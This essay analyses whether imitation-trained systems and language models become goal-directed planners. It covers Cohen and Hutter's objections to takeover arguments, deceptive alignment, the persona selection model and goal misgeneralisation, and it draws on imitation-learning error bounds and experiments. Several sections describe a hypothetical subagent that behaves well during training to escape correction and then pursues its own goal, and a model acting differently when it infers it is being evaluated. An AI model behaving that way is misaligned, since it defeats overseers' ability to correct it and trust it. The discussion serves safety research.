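The historical part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Nobody has been able to take control of humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it is little evidence of what people would do with the opportunity. An imitator with abilities or resources that no person has had would face a situation the demonstrations don't cover. The claim that few people would accept extinction doesn't depend on the historical record, and it is harder to dispute.

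Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is also much narrower than the claim that imitators aren't consequentialist. They accept that a predictor may need to simulate human planning, which they describe as a bit lazy and fairly high in quality, but they deny that it would need a planner that uses every available resource to make sure of its goal. A system trained on the conduct of a ruthless salesman might choose its words by predicting which lie will close the sale. It would be a consequentialist agent and do real harm without threatening anyone's survival.

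The conclusion also does not cover the assistants most people use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all of the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that developers keep close to a purely predictive base model.

### Human planning and optimal planning

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in terms of simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often simpler than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator will model some human actions as optimal. In similar situations it will then do what is optimal, which typically involves taking control of humanity to guarantee X.

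They deny that human actions would ever look optimal in this sense. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is trying hard, but nobody would mistake this for taking over the world to make sure the paper is good. They think the argument is plausible only because it relies on two different ideas of competence, ordinary good work in the training data and total control in the conclusion.

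They also deny that an imitator would act on such a description even if it fitted a few situations. A predictor's explanation has to cover the whole dataset, and it would be strange for that explanation to be that people act like people in most situations but optimally in a handful of others. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change to an explanation that would make it fit the data better.

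The missing horizon shows how this correction would work. Suppose that describing the courier's five-day limit takes 10 bits, and that the learner halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit. The initial odds then favour the planner without a limit by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1. The courier passes the permit office without queueing. If this had a 99% probability under the limited planner and 1% under the unlimited one, the odds move by a factor of 99 toward the limited planner. After two such days, the odds favour the limited planner by more than nine to one.

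Krueger's original post doesn't mention optimal action or extinction. His example needs only a planner that looks further ahead than the person it copies. That mistake can survive training if the person's recorded choices would be the same under either horizon, even if they aren't optimal. If the courier never passes a permit office, or anything else with a small lasting benefit, the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the wrong planner. So Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong for a model trained on a vast range of human conduct, which includes many people declining to plan decades ahead, but weaker for a model trained on one person doing one job.

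A gradually trained network also needn't compare complete explanations as this calculation does. It might first learn something like general planning and only later learn the limits and shortcuts that make the planning human. In between, it could be a capable planner without those restrictions. This matters most if a developer stops training too early or lets the system act while it is still learning. The direction of the errors isn't obvious, though. When Leela's network departed from the search it had learned from, it often played too safely.

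### A plan and its execution

Cohen and Hutter reconstruct another argument from a remark Yudkowsky made on Twitter in 2023. In their reconstruction, an imitator that can simulate humans doing means-end reasoning contains the ability to do such reasoning. The part that does this reasoning will probably discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over humans, and will therefore do so.

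Yudkowsky's remark, as Cohen and Hutter quote it in their reference list, contains only the claim about ability. It resembles Arbital's statement that an AI imitating a consequentialist must represent consequentialism somewhere. Someone could accept this and reject every claim about control, so Cohen and Hutter's main objection is to a conclusion that Yudkowsky didn't draw in the remark.

They point out that a means-end reasoner is a procedure that takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the procedure plans how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and paying from a bank account. When it finishes, the plan is a set of values in a computer's memory, and no factory will receive an order unless something sends the emails.

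Producing the plan could carry it out only if the planner's available actions consisted of writing those same values into memory. But simulating a person doesn't require giving the planner such actions, because people don't act by writing values into an imitator's memory. The same procedure can also serve opposite goals within a single prediction. A model that continues a detective story may plan the murderer's escape and then the detective's pursuit without adopting either goal.

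This is a good answer to the idea that a planning subroutine would break out of the imitator, but the imitator can still act as a planner. Once a developer puts the model in charge of the van, its predictions become actions and the plan has consequences. The plan still serves the courier's goal, or whatever the model mistook for it, so the result is the machine Christiano described, subject to the errors that worried Krueger.

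### Planning what to think about

Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) concerns planning that serves the task itself. Some people had proposed building a superintelligence that only answers questions, which they thought would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that such a system "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to decide which knowledge to acquire and how to find a good answer among the possible ones. These decisions lead to subgoals such as choosing efficient strategies and improving its own code.

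In Cohen and Hutter's version of this argument, which is about imitators, very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention, and the goal of those decisions is an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so the part that directs attention will recognise this and take control. Yudkowsky's post warns more generally that a powerful optimiser with different values is frightening even if it only wants to answer questions. The post isn't about imitators, and it doesn't spell out the last steps, about taking control.

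Cohen and Hutter doubt that controlling humanity would help much with a goal as short-term as one accurate prediction. They mainly object that the part directing attention, which they call a subagent, would have no reason to think its choices affect the outside world.

To choose between checking the radio and estimating traffic, the subagent needs a model of what each choice does. In a simple model, the choice changes only the later steps of the calculation. In a more elaborate one, it changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which then affects everything around it. Both models fit the subagent's experience so far, because engineers build computers so that which calculation runs has no visible effect outside the computer until an output appears. A learner that prefers simple explanations would therefore adopt the simple model.

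Cohen and Hutter argue that the elaborate model adds complexity, even though a good predictor of people must already know a great deal about Earth, including the computer on which it runs. That knowledge covers only the choices the computer really makes. A planner has to compare choices it might make, so it also needs a rule for inserting a hypothetical choice into its picture of the world and working out the result.

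If they are right, the subagent is like Arbital's chess program, which plans within one narrow domain and can't follow a chain of effects beyond it. An imitator could then do a lot of planning about what to calculate next without making any plans about the outside world.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a forum post from 2022, gives probably the best reply. It argues that a sufficiently general predictor would know that people act on its predictions once it is in use. It would already be making thousands of decisions a second about what to calculate, and training would have shaped those decisions to improve accuracy. When it became able to do something new, such as getting more computing power, using that ability to improve accuracy would be a natural extension. The post presents this as a default assumption, not a firm prediction.

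Critics in the comments answered that training would weaken any part of a network that makes a worse prediction now so that later predictions will be easier. The training data are fixed, so the later predictions don't become easier, and gradient descent weakens whatever caused the error. The post's author replied that a clever enough planner would behave well until training was over. One critic pointed out that a system which behaves well only in training could do anything afterwards, including crash or display a picture of a paperclip, and asked why we should expect it to have a plan for the world in particular.

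That question has no good answer yet, but the rejoinder shows that Cohen and Hutter's simple model is less secure after training than during it. A language model in use receives its own earlier output and people's replies to it, so its input contains evidence that its output has effects. That evidence would give the model a reason to influence the world only if it also had a goal that extends beyond the present prediction, and imitation training doesn't obviously supply one.

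### Imitating in order to escape correction

Deceptive alignment assumes that a system has a goal of its own. The system behaves as training demands so that training won't change that goal, then pursues it once people start using the system. Hubinger and colleagues described this scenario in 2019. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the version they criticise is an adaptation, since the original examples involve reinforcement learning, but they add that Hubinger takes the argument to apply to any kind of machine learning.

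In the adapted version, a subagent inside the imitator controls its output. The subagent believes it runs on a machine on Earth, its answers during training affect how its weights change, and its answers during use will affect the world. It therefore answers as a human would until training ends, then does whatever serves its goal.

Cohen and Hutter reject the assumption that a subagent would naturally come to hold these beliefs. Training keeps a subagent only if it helps the network predict. A subagent that treats the world as ending with its current answer can help just as much as one that thinks about next year. It also doesn't need a view about which object in the world it is, since current planning programs plan well without one.

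They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Because the network's output has to match human actions, another part of the network must predict what a human would do. During training, the subagent contributes only by approving that part's answer, which they say a rock could do. Training would then tend to replace the subagent with something that always approves, or put its weights to better use. Choosing between approval and disapproval also gives the subagent far too little control to cancel out the changes that gradient descent makes to its many weights.

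If the subagent and the imitating part shared weights, the subagent could be harder to remove. Cohen and Hutter still expect its unused abilities to fade. They compare it to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists in audio recordings. If its developers stop training it on audio, its ability to identify artists will fade as training adjusts the shared weights for pictures. Cohen and Hutter concede that this is "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on the network's design.

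Their claim about weights is open to a mathematical objection. Suppose the subagent sets a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the human-like answer passes through, with

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ is a number the subagent computes. The changes that gradient descent makes to the subagent through this gate are proportional to $g(1-g)$. This factor is 0.25 when the gate is half open but only about 0.001 when $g = 0.999$. A subagent that approves almost completely would therefore change very slowly. Other common training techniques, such as steadily shrinking all the weights, could still wear it away. The objection also leaves unexplained how the subagent arose, since a part that adds nothing to accuracy gives gradient descent no reason to build it.

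There is better evidence against their claim about beliefs. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a language model on documents about itself. The documents stated that the model adds type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) only when someone is evaluating it. Afterwards, the model added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. So a model can learn a description of its own situation from text and act on it, even when predicting other people's text accurately doesn't seem to require this. But the experimenters had supplied the behaviour as well as the description, and nothing in the result suggests that the model had a goal to protect.

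### What greater ability would do

The cases also differ in what happens as capability increases. A person gets better at achieving her own goals, while an imitator is only supposed to become a closer copy of the person as she was.

Suppose the courier averages 15 minutes a trip, and the best possible choices would average 13. A small network trained on her trips might average 17, because it often misjudges the traffic. With more weights and more records, a network that predicts her should improve until it averages 15 and then stop, whereas one that plans to achieve its own goal of arriving early should continue towards 13. The network that predicts her uses its extra ability to reproduce her choices more accurately, including her mistakes, much as Yudkowsky's actress can know more than the person she plays.

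The comparison depends on how the developer runs the network. If the courier takes a wrong turn on one trip in fifty and loses 10 minutes each time, those mistakes add 0.2 minutes to her average. A system that always takes the most probable action, instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities, will never take the wrong turn, so it will beat her average without having any goal of its own.

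Matching the courier's average also doesn't prove that a network has no goal of its own, because a deceptive planner would match her for as long as it believed training was continuing. Extra capability can't correct the missing horizon if none of the records show whether the horizon exists. The test is more informative when the courier's aims and the network's suspected goal would lead to different actions, as when the network has data about roadworks that the courier lacks. Even then, the test can't distinguish planning that models the courier from planning how best to predict her, since both bring the network closer to her behaviour.

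Cohen and Hutter draw a similar contrast between imitators and systems trained to be as competent as possible. The contrast also explains why developers may not stay with imitation. Christiano expected users to want help with tasks they can't do themselves, which a more faithful copy of a user doesn't provide.

### Language models as players of characters

A language model learns from millions of writers with different goals, so there is no single demonstrator whose goals it could inherit. Many researchers therefore compare it to an author or actor who can portray many characters. Marks and colleagues call their version of this idea the persona selection model, and credit the idea to earlier writers. They say that during pretraining, when a model only predicts text, it learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. Later training refines one character, the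 Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by a purely predictive version of Claude. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance of getting the job. To write that continuation, the model had to represent what David wanted and how a weak reference would help him get it. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals to David but are more cautious about attributing them to the model.

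On this view, whose goals an imitator serves depends on the text it is continuing. Its planning serves the courier's goals when it continues her diary and a thief's goals when it continues his. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes a model's performance of the Assistant before later training as pure roleplay. That makes a purely imitative model fairly safe when the character is decent, and less so when the character isn't.

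The character may also come from fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, using a phrase about not revealing a secret goal. The model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that any of Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They think the model was choosing a plausible secret for an AI character, and the paperclip maximiser is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

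Cohen and Hutter discuss a possibility from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator comes to treat its own recent actions as the beginning of a story about a superintelligence and continues the story until the AI takes over. They reply that this is unlikely unless someone deliberately sets up such a story. Even then, the imitator would be copying a human author, who can write that a character takes over the world but can't write a plan that would work. This is reassuring about superhuman plans, but less so about plans that humans can write, such as a convincing fraudulent email, if the model has the tools to send one.

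Even if a character has the goals, something else in the model might have goals too. *The persona selection model*, the forum version of the same essay, describes a range of answers. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", in which an agent behind the Assistant uses it as a puppet for its own ends. At the other end, the model is like a neutral operating system running a simulation in which the Assistant lives. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they see the question of whether agency exists outside the Assistant as important and open.

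The character could also influence the model. Dumas, commenting on the essay, suggests that in one of its experiments Claude's character steered the text toward an outcome it preferred, even outside the Assistant's part of the dialogue. He also mentions anecdotes about models that only predict text, in which a character announces that whatever someone writes in a magic book will shape the rest of the story, and then writes in it. The words become part of the model's input, so they do affect what follows. A simulated planner might therefore be able to influence the world without a hidden agent behind it, as long as the model keeps predicting what the planner would do next.

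So it matters what sort of character later training selects. *LLMs roleplay characters*, another forum post, calls the Assistant a weird character and says that the major developers other than Anthropic put almost no effort into making it coherent. If so, the model has to fill in much of the Assistant's personality, possibly including its goals, from similar characters in the training data.

The strongest objection to inferring goals from any of these descriptions is that a training objective doesn't settle what the trained system is. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a mathematics problem isn't thinking about either, and a monk can use his brain to decide on celibacy. Similarly, training a model to predict text doesn't mean that its internal computations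 are about predicting text, or that accurate prediction is its goal.

This objection undermines both the reassurance that a model can't have goals because it only predicts and the worry that a capable predictor must want accurate predictions badly enough to take over the world for them. It also applies to the character view, to the extent that view relies on how developers train the models.

Marks and colleagues therefore also look at evidence from inside the networks. Researchers have found features that are active when a model reads text by people who are being secretive, sarcastic or sycophantic. Strengthening one of these features makes the Assistant behave in the same way, so its traits depend at least partly on what the model learned about other characters. This is good evidence that the model represents the Assistant in the same way as it represents David and Linda. It doesn't rule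 out a planner outside the character, since such a planner could control the character through the same features.

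## What imitators do in situations the demonstrations did not cover

An agent that plans and an agent that has learned the planner's usual answers may behave identically until something unusual happens. When a road closes, a consequentialist demonstrator predicts the effects and replans. An imitator applies whatever pattern it learned from the records. It will also replan if it learned to compare predicted outcomes, but not if it only learned to go north, as it could have in the example of the courier and the two bridges.

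An imitator can often handle a new situation by extending the patterns it has learned from an expert's behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count this as an advantage of imitation when the new situation has a similar structure. They also say that imitators are not generally meant to discover new strategies. A planner, by contrast, looks for a new strategy when its usual one stops working.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

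An imitator's own errors can lead it into unfamiliar situations, even if the world doesn't change. Suppose a model imitates a skilled driver on a mountain road, where a trip takes $T = 100$ steering decisions. In the situations the driver gets into, the model chooses wrongly once in a thousand decisions. After a wrong choice, the car drifts towards the edge and the camera shows a view that isn't in the demonstrations, because the driver never drifted. The model may then keep making mistakes until the trip ends.

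Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost of a trip. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the model would choose differently from the driver at step $t$ of one of *her* trips, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. If the driver always acts the same way in the same situation, we can derive the bound as follows:

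1. Until its first mistake, the model takes the driver's actions and so visits the same situations as she would. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
2. We know nothing about what the model does after that. At worst, it pays the full cost at step $t$ and at every later step, which is at most $T$ in total.
3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

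$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\, T = T^2\epsilon$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the model's policy and $\pi^*$ is the driver's. For the mountain road, the bound is 10 lost steps per trip. If the model really does go wrong at every step after its first mistake, it loses about 4.9 steps on average. On a road twice as long it loses about 18.8, nearly four times as many. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

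Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained an imitator to play the video game Super Mario Bros. from a planner's demonstrations. The planner could simulate exactly what each action would lead to. The imitator received features of the screen and chose which of four buttons to press five times a second. It often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never showed the character right next to an obstacle. From that position, the planner could have found a way over by simulating a few button presses. The imitator had learned when the planner jumps, which did not help once it was already against the obstacle.

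More records of the planner's play didn't improve the imitator, since they didn't include the situations in which it failed. Similarly, in a racing game with a track that floats in space, extra laps by a human demonstrator didn't reduce the number of times the imitator fell off, because the laps were all similar and didn't show it how to recover.

However, the Mario imitator consisted of four linear classifiers, which multiply each screen feature by a weight and add up the results, so it was too simple to contain a search. A large network trained on the same records might have learned enough about jumping to get over the obstacle.

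### Asking about the imitator's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's records.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the records, train on all of them, and return to step 2.

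After 15 rounds, the racing imitator no longer fell off the track. In Mario, the best version travelled an average of about 3,030 units on stages roughly 4,250 units long, and it had learned to get unstuck.

DAgger changes the bound because it measures errors in the situations that the imitator reaches. If the imitator errs there with probability $\epsilon$, it does at most $uT\epsilon$ worse than the demonstrator, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can worsen the total result if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the driver can recover from any mistake by losing three steps, then $u = 3$ and the imitator loses at most 0.3 steps per trip. But if one wrong turn sends the car over the edge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, methods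 that can query the demonstrator do no better than plain cloning.

A DAgger imitator can learn the planner's answers without learning the procedure that produces them. The planner works out how to get over the obstacle from a position close to it, and the imitator adds this answer to the regularities it has already learned. It then behaves more like the planner in every kind of situation the questioning covered, but it could still fail at an obstacle with an unfamiliar shape.

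Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. Instead of averaging errors over steps, they considered the probability that the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at any point in a trip. Both are in the same situations until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whichever of them is driving. For models trained with the logarithmic loss to imitate a demonstrator that doesn't act randomly, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

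$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected reward instead of cost, $R$ is the largest total reward possible on one trip, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, and $n$ is the number of recorded trips. If the reward for each step is at most one unit, then $R = T$. When the model uses the same weights at every step, as most networks do, $|\Pi|$ need not grow with $T$, so the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the trip.

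This is consistent with the earlier bound. At a fixed error rate of one in a thousand steps, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 9.5% on the 100-step road to 18% on the 200-step road. Foster and colleagues prove that training on demonstrations of the longer road can prevent that rise. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

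The result may not hold if the demonstrator acts randomly, because the number of trips needed can still grow with the square of their length. It also requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's policy, and a small network copying a deep search may be unable to do so. Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make imitation even harder. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a case in which errors over $T$ steps can grow by a factor of $1.05^{T-2}$, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, that factor is about 119 if the cap doesn't apply.

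All these bounds assume that the imitator works in the demonstrator's environment. They limit how often an imitator strays from the driver's route on the road where she recorded her driving. If a landslide then blocks that road, even an imitator that made very few errors before the landslide may drive into the rocks.

### Learning to watch the brake light

An imitator can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of its input. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a pair of models with the same design, trained on the same driving records. One model sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the road with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The model that can't see the light drives well. The other model learns to brake when the light is on, because the light reliably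 accompanies braking in the records, even though the driver was braking for a pedestrian. When this model drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

Training encourages this mistake because people tend to keep doing what they were just doing. Suppose the driver starts or stops braking once every fifty frames of video. A model that repeats the previous frame's action is right 98% of the time and wrong only when she responds to something on the road.

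To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of imitators on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Both imitators in a pair had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the demonstrator's previous action as input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number on the screen. Both imitators predicted the demonstrator's choices almost perfectly in demonstrations they had not trained on. The imitator without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the data grew, while the other needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information predicted the demonstrator's choices better but played worse.

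Wang and colleagues compared two driving imitators in the realistic streets of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Only one was given information about where its car had recently been.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new records (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

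The imitator that better predicted the demonstrator's driving travelled about half as far as the other and crashed almost twice as often. A developer who chose between these models by their loss on new demonstrations would therefore pick the worse driver. The failure on star-shaped maps had a similar cause. Those models learned to continue the demonstrator's earlier steps but never learned to make the choice that set the route.

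We could expose the mistake by switching the light on by hand. The driver wouldn't brake, because the light has no bearing on whether the car will hit anyone. de Haan and colleagues used a related idea to repair their imitators. They trained one network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the game, and kept whichever scored best. On the simpler tasks this took only tens of trial runs. But choosing by score uses information about results, so this version is no longer pure imitation. They also tried choosing the subset by asking the demonstrator what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. This helped on the control tasks but not on Atari.

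Later work narrowed the problem and proposed other fixes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the "copycat problem", in which the misleading cue is the previous action. *GABRIL* (2025), which still describes this kind of confusion as common, uses recordings of where people looked to direct the imitator to the parts of the image that mattered to them. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) instead gives the imitator an explicit planning step when it acts. This beat existing methods when there were few demonstrations, which suggests that developers who want planning may do better to build it in than to rely on imitation to produce it.

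### Treating a guess as knowledge

Sometimes the records leave out information the demonstrator acted on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. The records include the box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew beforehand.

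Suppose an expert always opens whichever of two boxes contains a prize. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so a model trained on records of her doing this gives each choice a probability of one half. When she opens box 1, the model can correctly infer that the prize is there.

The trouble starts when the model chooses. It picks a box at random, say box 1, and then makes the same inference from its own choice. It now gives the prize a probability of one, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They show that the model can avoid it by treating its own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, which carries no information about where the prize was:

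$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second line omits $P(a \mid \theta)$, the probability that the expert would have opened box $a$ if the prize were in box $\theta$. That factor is useful evidence when the expert chooses the box but misleading when the model does. With the correction, the model stays uncertain until it opens the box, then learns from what it finds.

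This failure can make an imitator act very differently from a consequentialist in the same position. Suppose anyone may look inside a box before choosing, for a fee worth a tenth of the prize. A consequentialist who didn't know where the prize was would pay, because looking raises the expected winnings from 0.5 to 0.9 of a prize. The expert never pays because she already knows where the prize is, so an imitator trained on her games never pays either. Even if the imitator contained a planner, the planner would not pay to look if it used the false prediction that every box it opens will hold the prize.

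Ortega and colleagues note that the problem is smaller when the model's input is rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. Language models often lack that information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Because the people who wrote its training text usually knew the author they named, the model may treat its own guess, once it is part of the text, as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the claim with more confidence.

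Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the other five changed. The demonstrators knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves. A small transformer trained on their games could learn only the ten fixed digits. When it played, it guessed the other five and then predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the demonstrators. The researchers measured a divergence of 1.39 between the model's prediction and the true chance of success.

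Further training on the model's own games, with the failed attempts labelled as failures, reduced the divergence to 0.18, but the model's rate of finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. So the model had learned what followed from its own guesses without becoming much better at guessing. A model trained only on random play found the code just 0.05% of the time, which suggests that the first model's success still came mostly from the demonstrations.

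### Expecting to play badly later

Douglas and colleagues also found a failure that concerns a model's future actions. It affects models trained on games labelled with their results. When such a model plays, the developer sets the label to "win", and the model predicts what a player who went on to win would do. This training goes slightly beyond plain imitation because the labels contain information about outcomes.

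In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, so choosing them is the best strategy. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next. Starting with a diamond and choosing a heart later loses.

Suppose the training data come from people who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond play the two more diamonds they need to win, while half of those who start with a heart win. One third of the winners therefore started with a diamond and two thirds with a heart. A model that perfectly predicts how winners play will start with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it did start with a diamond, it would always play two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did.

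When deciding whether to play a diamond, a planner would consider how it would itself play afterward, but the model's choice reflects how the people in its data would play afterward. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and it makes the model avoid strategies that need several good moves in a row. A bigger network or more games by the same players would not help, since the model's predictions about those players are already correct.

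Training the model on its own games does help. If the developer repeatedly trains the model to predict the games it wins, the probability of starting with a diamond rises from one third to one half after the first round, then to two thirds, then to four fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that in problems with finitely many states and steps, repeating this training makes a model approach an optimal strategy if it initially gives every action some probability.

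A model trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) played against random moves with its label set to "win". It scored 0.71 on average when it went first, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83. The researchers' measure of incoherence did not fall steadily over the two rounds, but their proof guarantees a decrease only in the long run. They had not yet tested full-scale language models.

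The training that makes the card-game model plan its moves coherently is no longer imitation of the original players. Each round keeps the games that were won, so results determine which actions the model learns. In the padlock experiment, by contrast, the developer used results only to correct the model's expectations. Either way, a model trained purely on other people's actions may lack an accurate idea of what will happen when *it* acts, which a planner needs.

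### Running past the coin

An imitator could avoid all of these failures and still pursue the wrong goal. The best-known experiments on this trained agents with rewards rather than demonstrations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, which was at the far right of every training level.

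The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one training rewarded. This differs from the Mario imitator's failure beside the obstacle, where the ability was missing.

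Another version of the experiment separated color from shape. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In a different version, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When Langosco and colleagues made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

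Placing coins randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins placed anywhere. In a maze where the target was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, though, agents kept using its location as a guide until the region where it could appear was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent did generalise to the coin when it kept learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards.

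The same ambiguity arises in imitation. A player who wants coins and a player who just runs right would produce the same recordings in the original levels, so a clone of either could learn to run right. But we can't tell from the experiment how often a clone of the coin-seeking player would do so. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal when these are simpler or provide more frequent feedback. Simplicity could have the same effect in imitation, but the frequency of feedback probably matters less, because the imitator has a recorded action to match at every step.

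It is also unclear whether the CoinRun agent has a goal at all. It may be pursuing an outcome, reaching the right-hand end, or it may just be following a rule such as "keep moving right and jump over things". Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by whether the agent's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than it fits an unoptimised policy, so their definition does not require the agent to plan.

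### When the demonstrator follows a rule

None of these experiments compares an imitator of a rule-follower with an imitator of someone who pursues the outcome the rule usually produces, and neither do the 2025 papers on gaze and continuous actions. We can only infer from related results what would lead an imitator to follow the rule or pursue the outcome in new situations.

Suppose a pharmacist hands over a drug if, and only if, there is a signed prescription. In her ordinary records, the signed prescriptions are safe for the patient and the unsigned requests are not, so an imitator trained on them could learn either to check for a signature or to predict harm to the patient. Then the signature system fails, and a patient needs the insulin she has taken for years. The pharmacist and the imitator that checks for signatures refuse, while the imitator that predicts harm hands over the insulin.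 If a signed prescription is for ten times the normal dose, only the imitator that predicts harm refuses to fill it.

The most useful records are those in which the rule and the outcome call for different actions. A few such records can make one explanation much more likely, as the courier's trips past the permit office did, and the effect of the 2% of random coins suggests that they can strongly affect a trained network too. They also need to be varied, because if all of them involve painkillers, the imitator may learn to follow the rule for painkillers and to go by safety for insulin.

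If the records contain no such cases, the result depends on which pattern is easier to learn. A signature is visible on the form, while predicting harm requires knowledge of medicine, so a network biased toward simple cues would probably extend the rule to these cases. But a rule with forty exceptions could be harder to learn than the outcome it protects. Previous training could also influence how a language model continues the pharmacist's records, since it has already learned from accounts of people who bend rules in emergencies and of officials who refuse to.

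The training method can also favour the pursuit of outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning may transfer better to changed conditions, according to Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, but that could be a disadvantage when the system is imitating a rule-follower. If the method infers a reward for handing over drugs with signatures, a system that maximises this reward has a reason to get more signatures, perhaps by pestering doctors or forging them. The agent that collected useless keys made a similar mistake by treating a means as something worth having.

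An imitator may also learn to rely on a by-product of the demonstrator's decisions instead of the rule or the outcome. If a printer produces a label whenever the pharmacist approves a request, the label predicts her next action better than the signature does, and the imitator may wait for it, as the driving model waited for the brake light.

Breaking a rule once can also make an imitator more likely to break it again. Suppose that 99% of the pharmacists in the records are strict and hand over a drug without a signature only 0.1% of the time when asked. The other 1% are lax and do so half the time. At first, a model should give a probability of about 0.6% to handing over the drug without a signature. After it has done so once, the probability that it is continuing a lax pharmacist's record rises to 83%, and the probability that it will break the rule the next time someone asks rises to 42%.

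If the model's probabilities are exactly right, this reproduces the real mixture of pharmacists, and a developer who wanted a strict one has chosen the wrong records. But the first violation could instead come from a small error in the model. A strict pharmacist who noticed such a slip would go back to the rule, whereas the model would treat it as evidence about which pharmacist it is imitating, much as Ortega's model treated its own guess as evidence about the prize.

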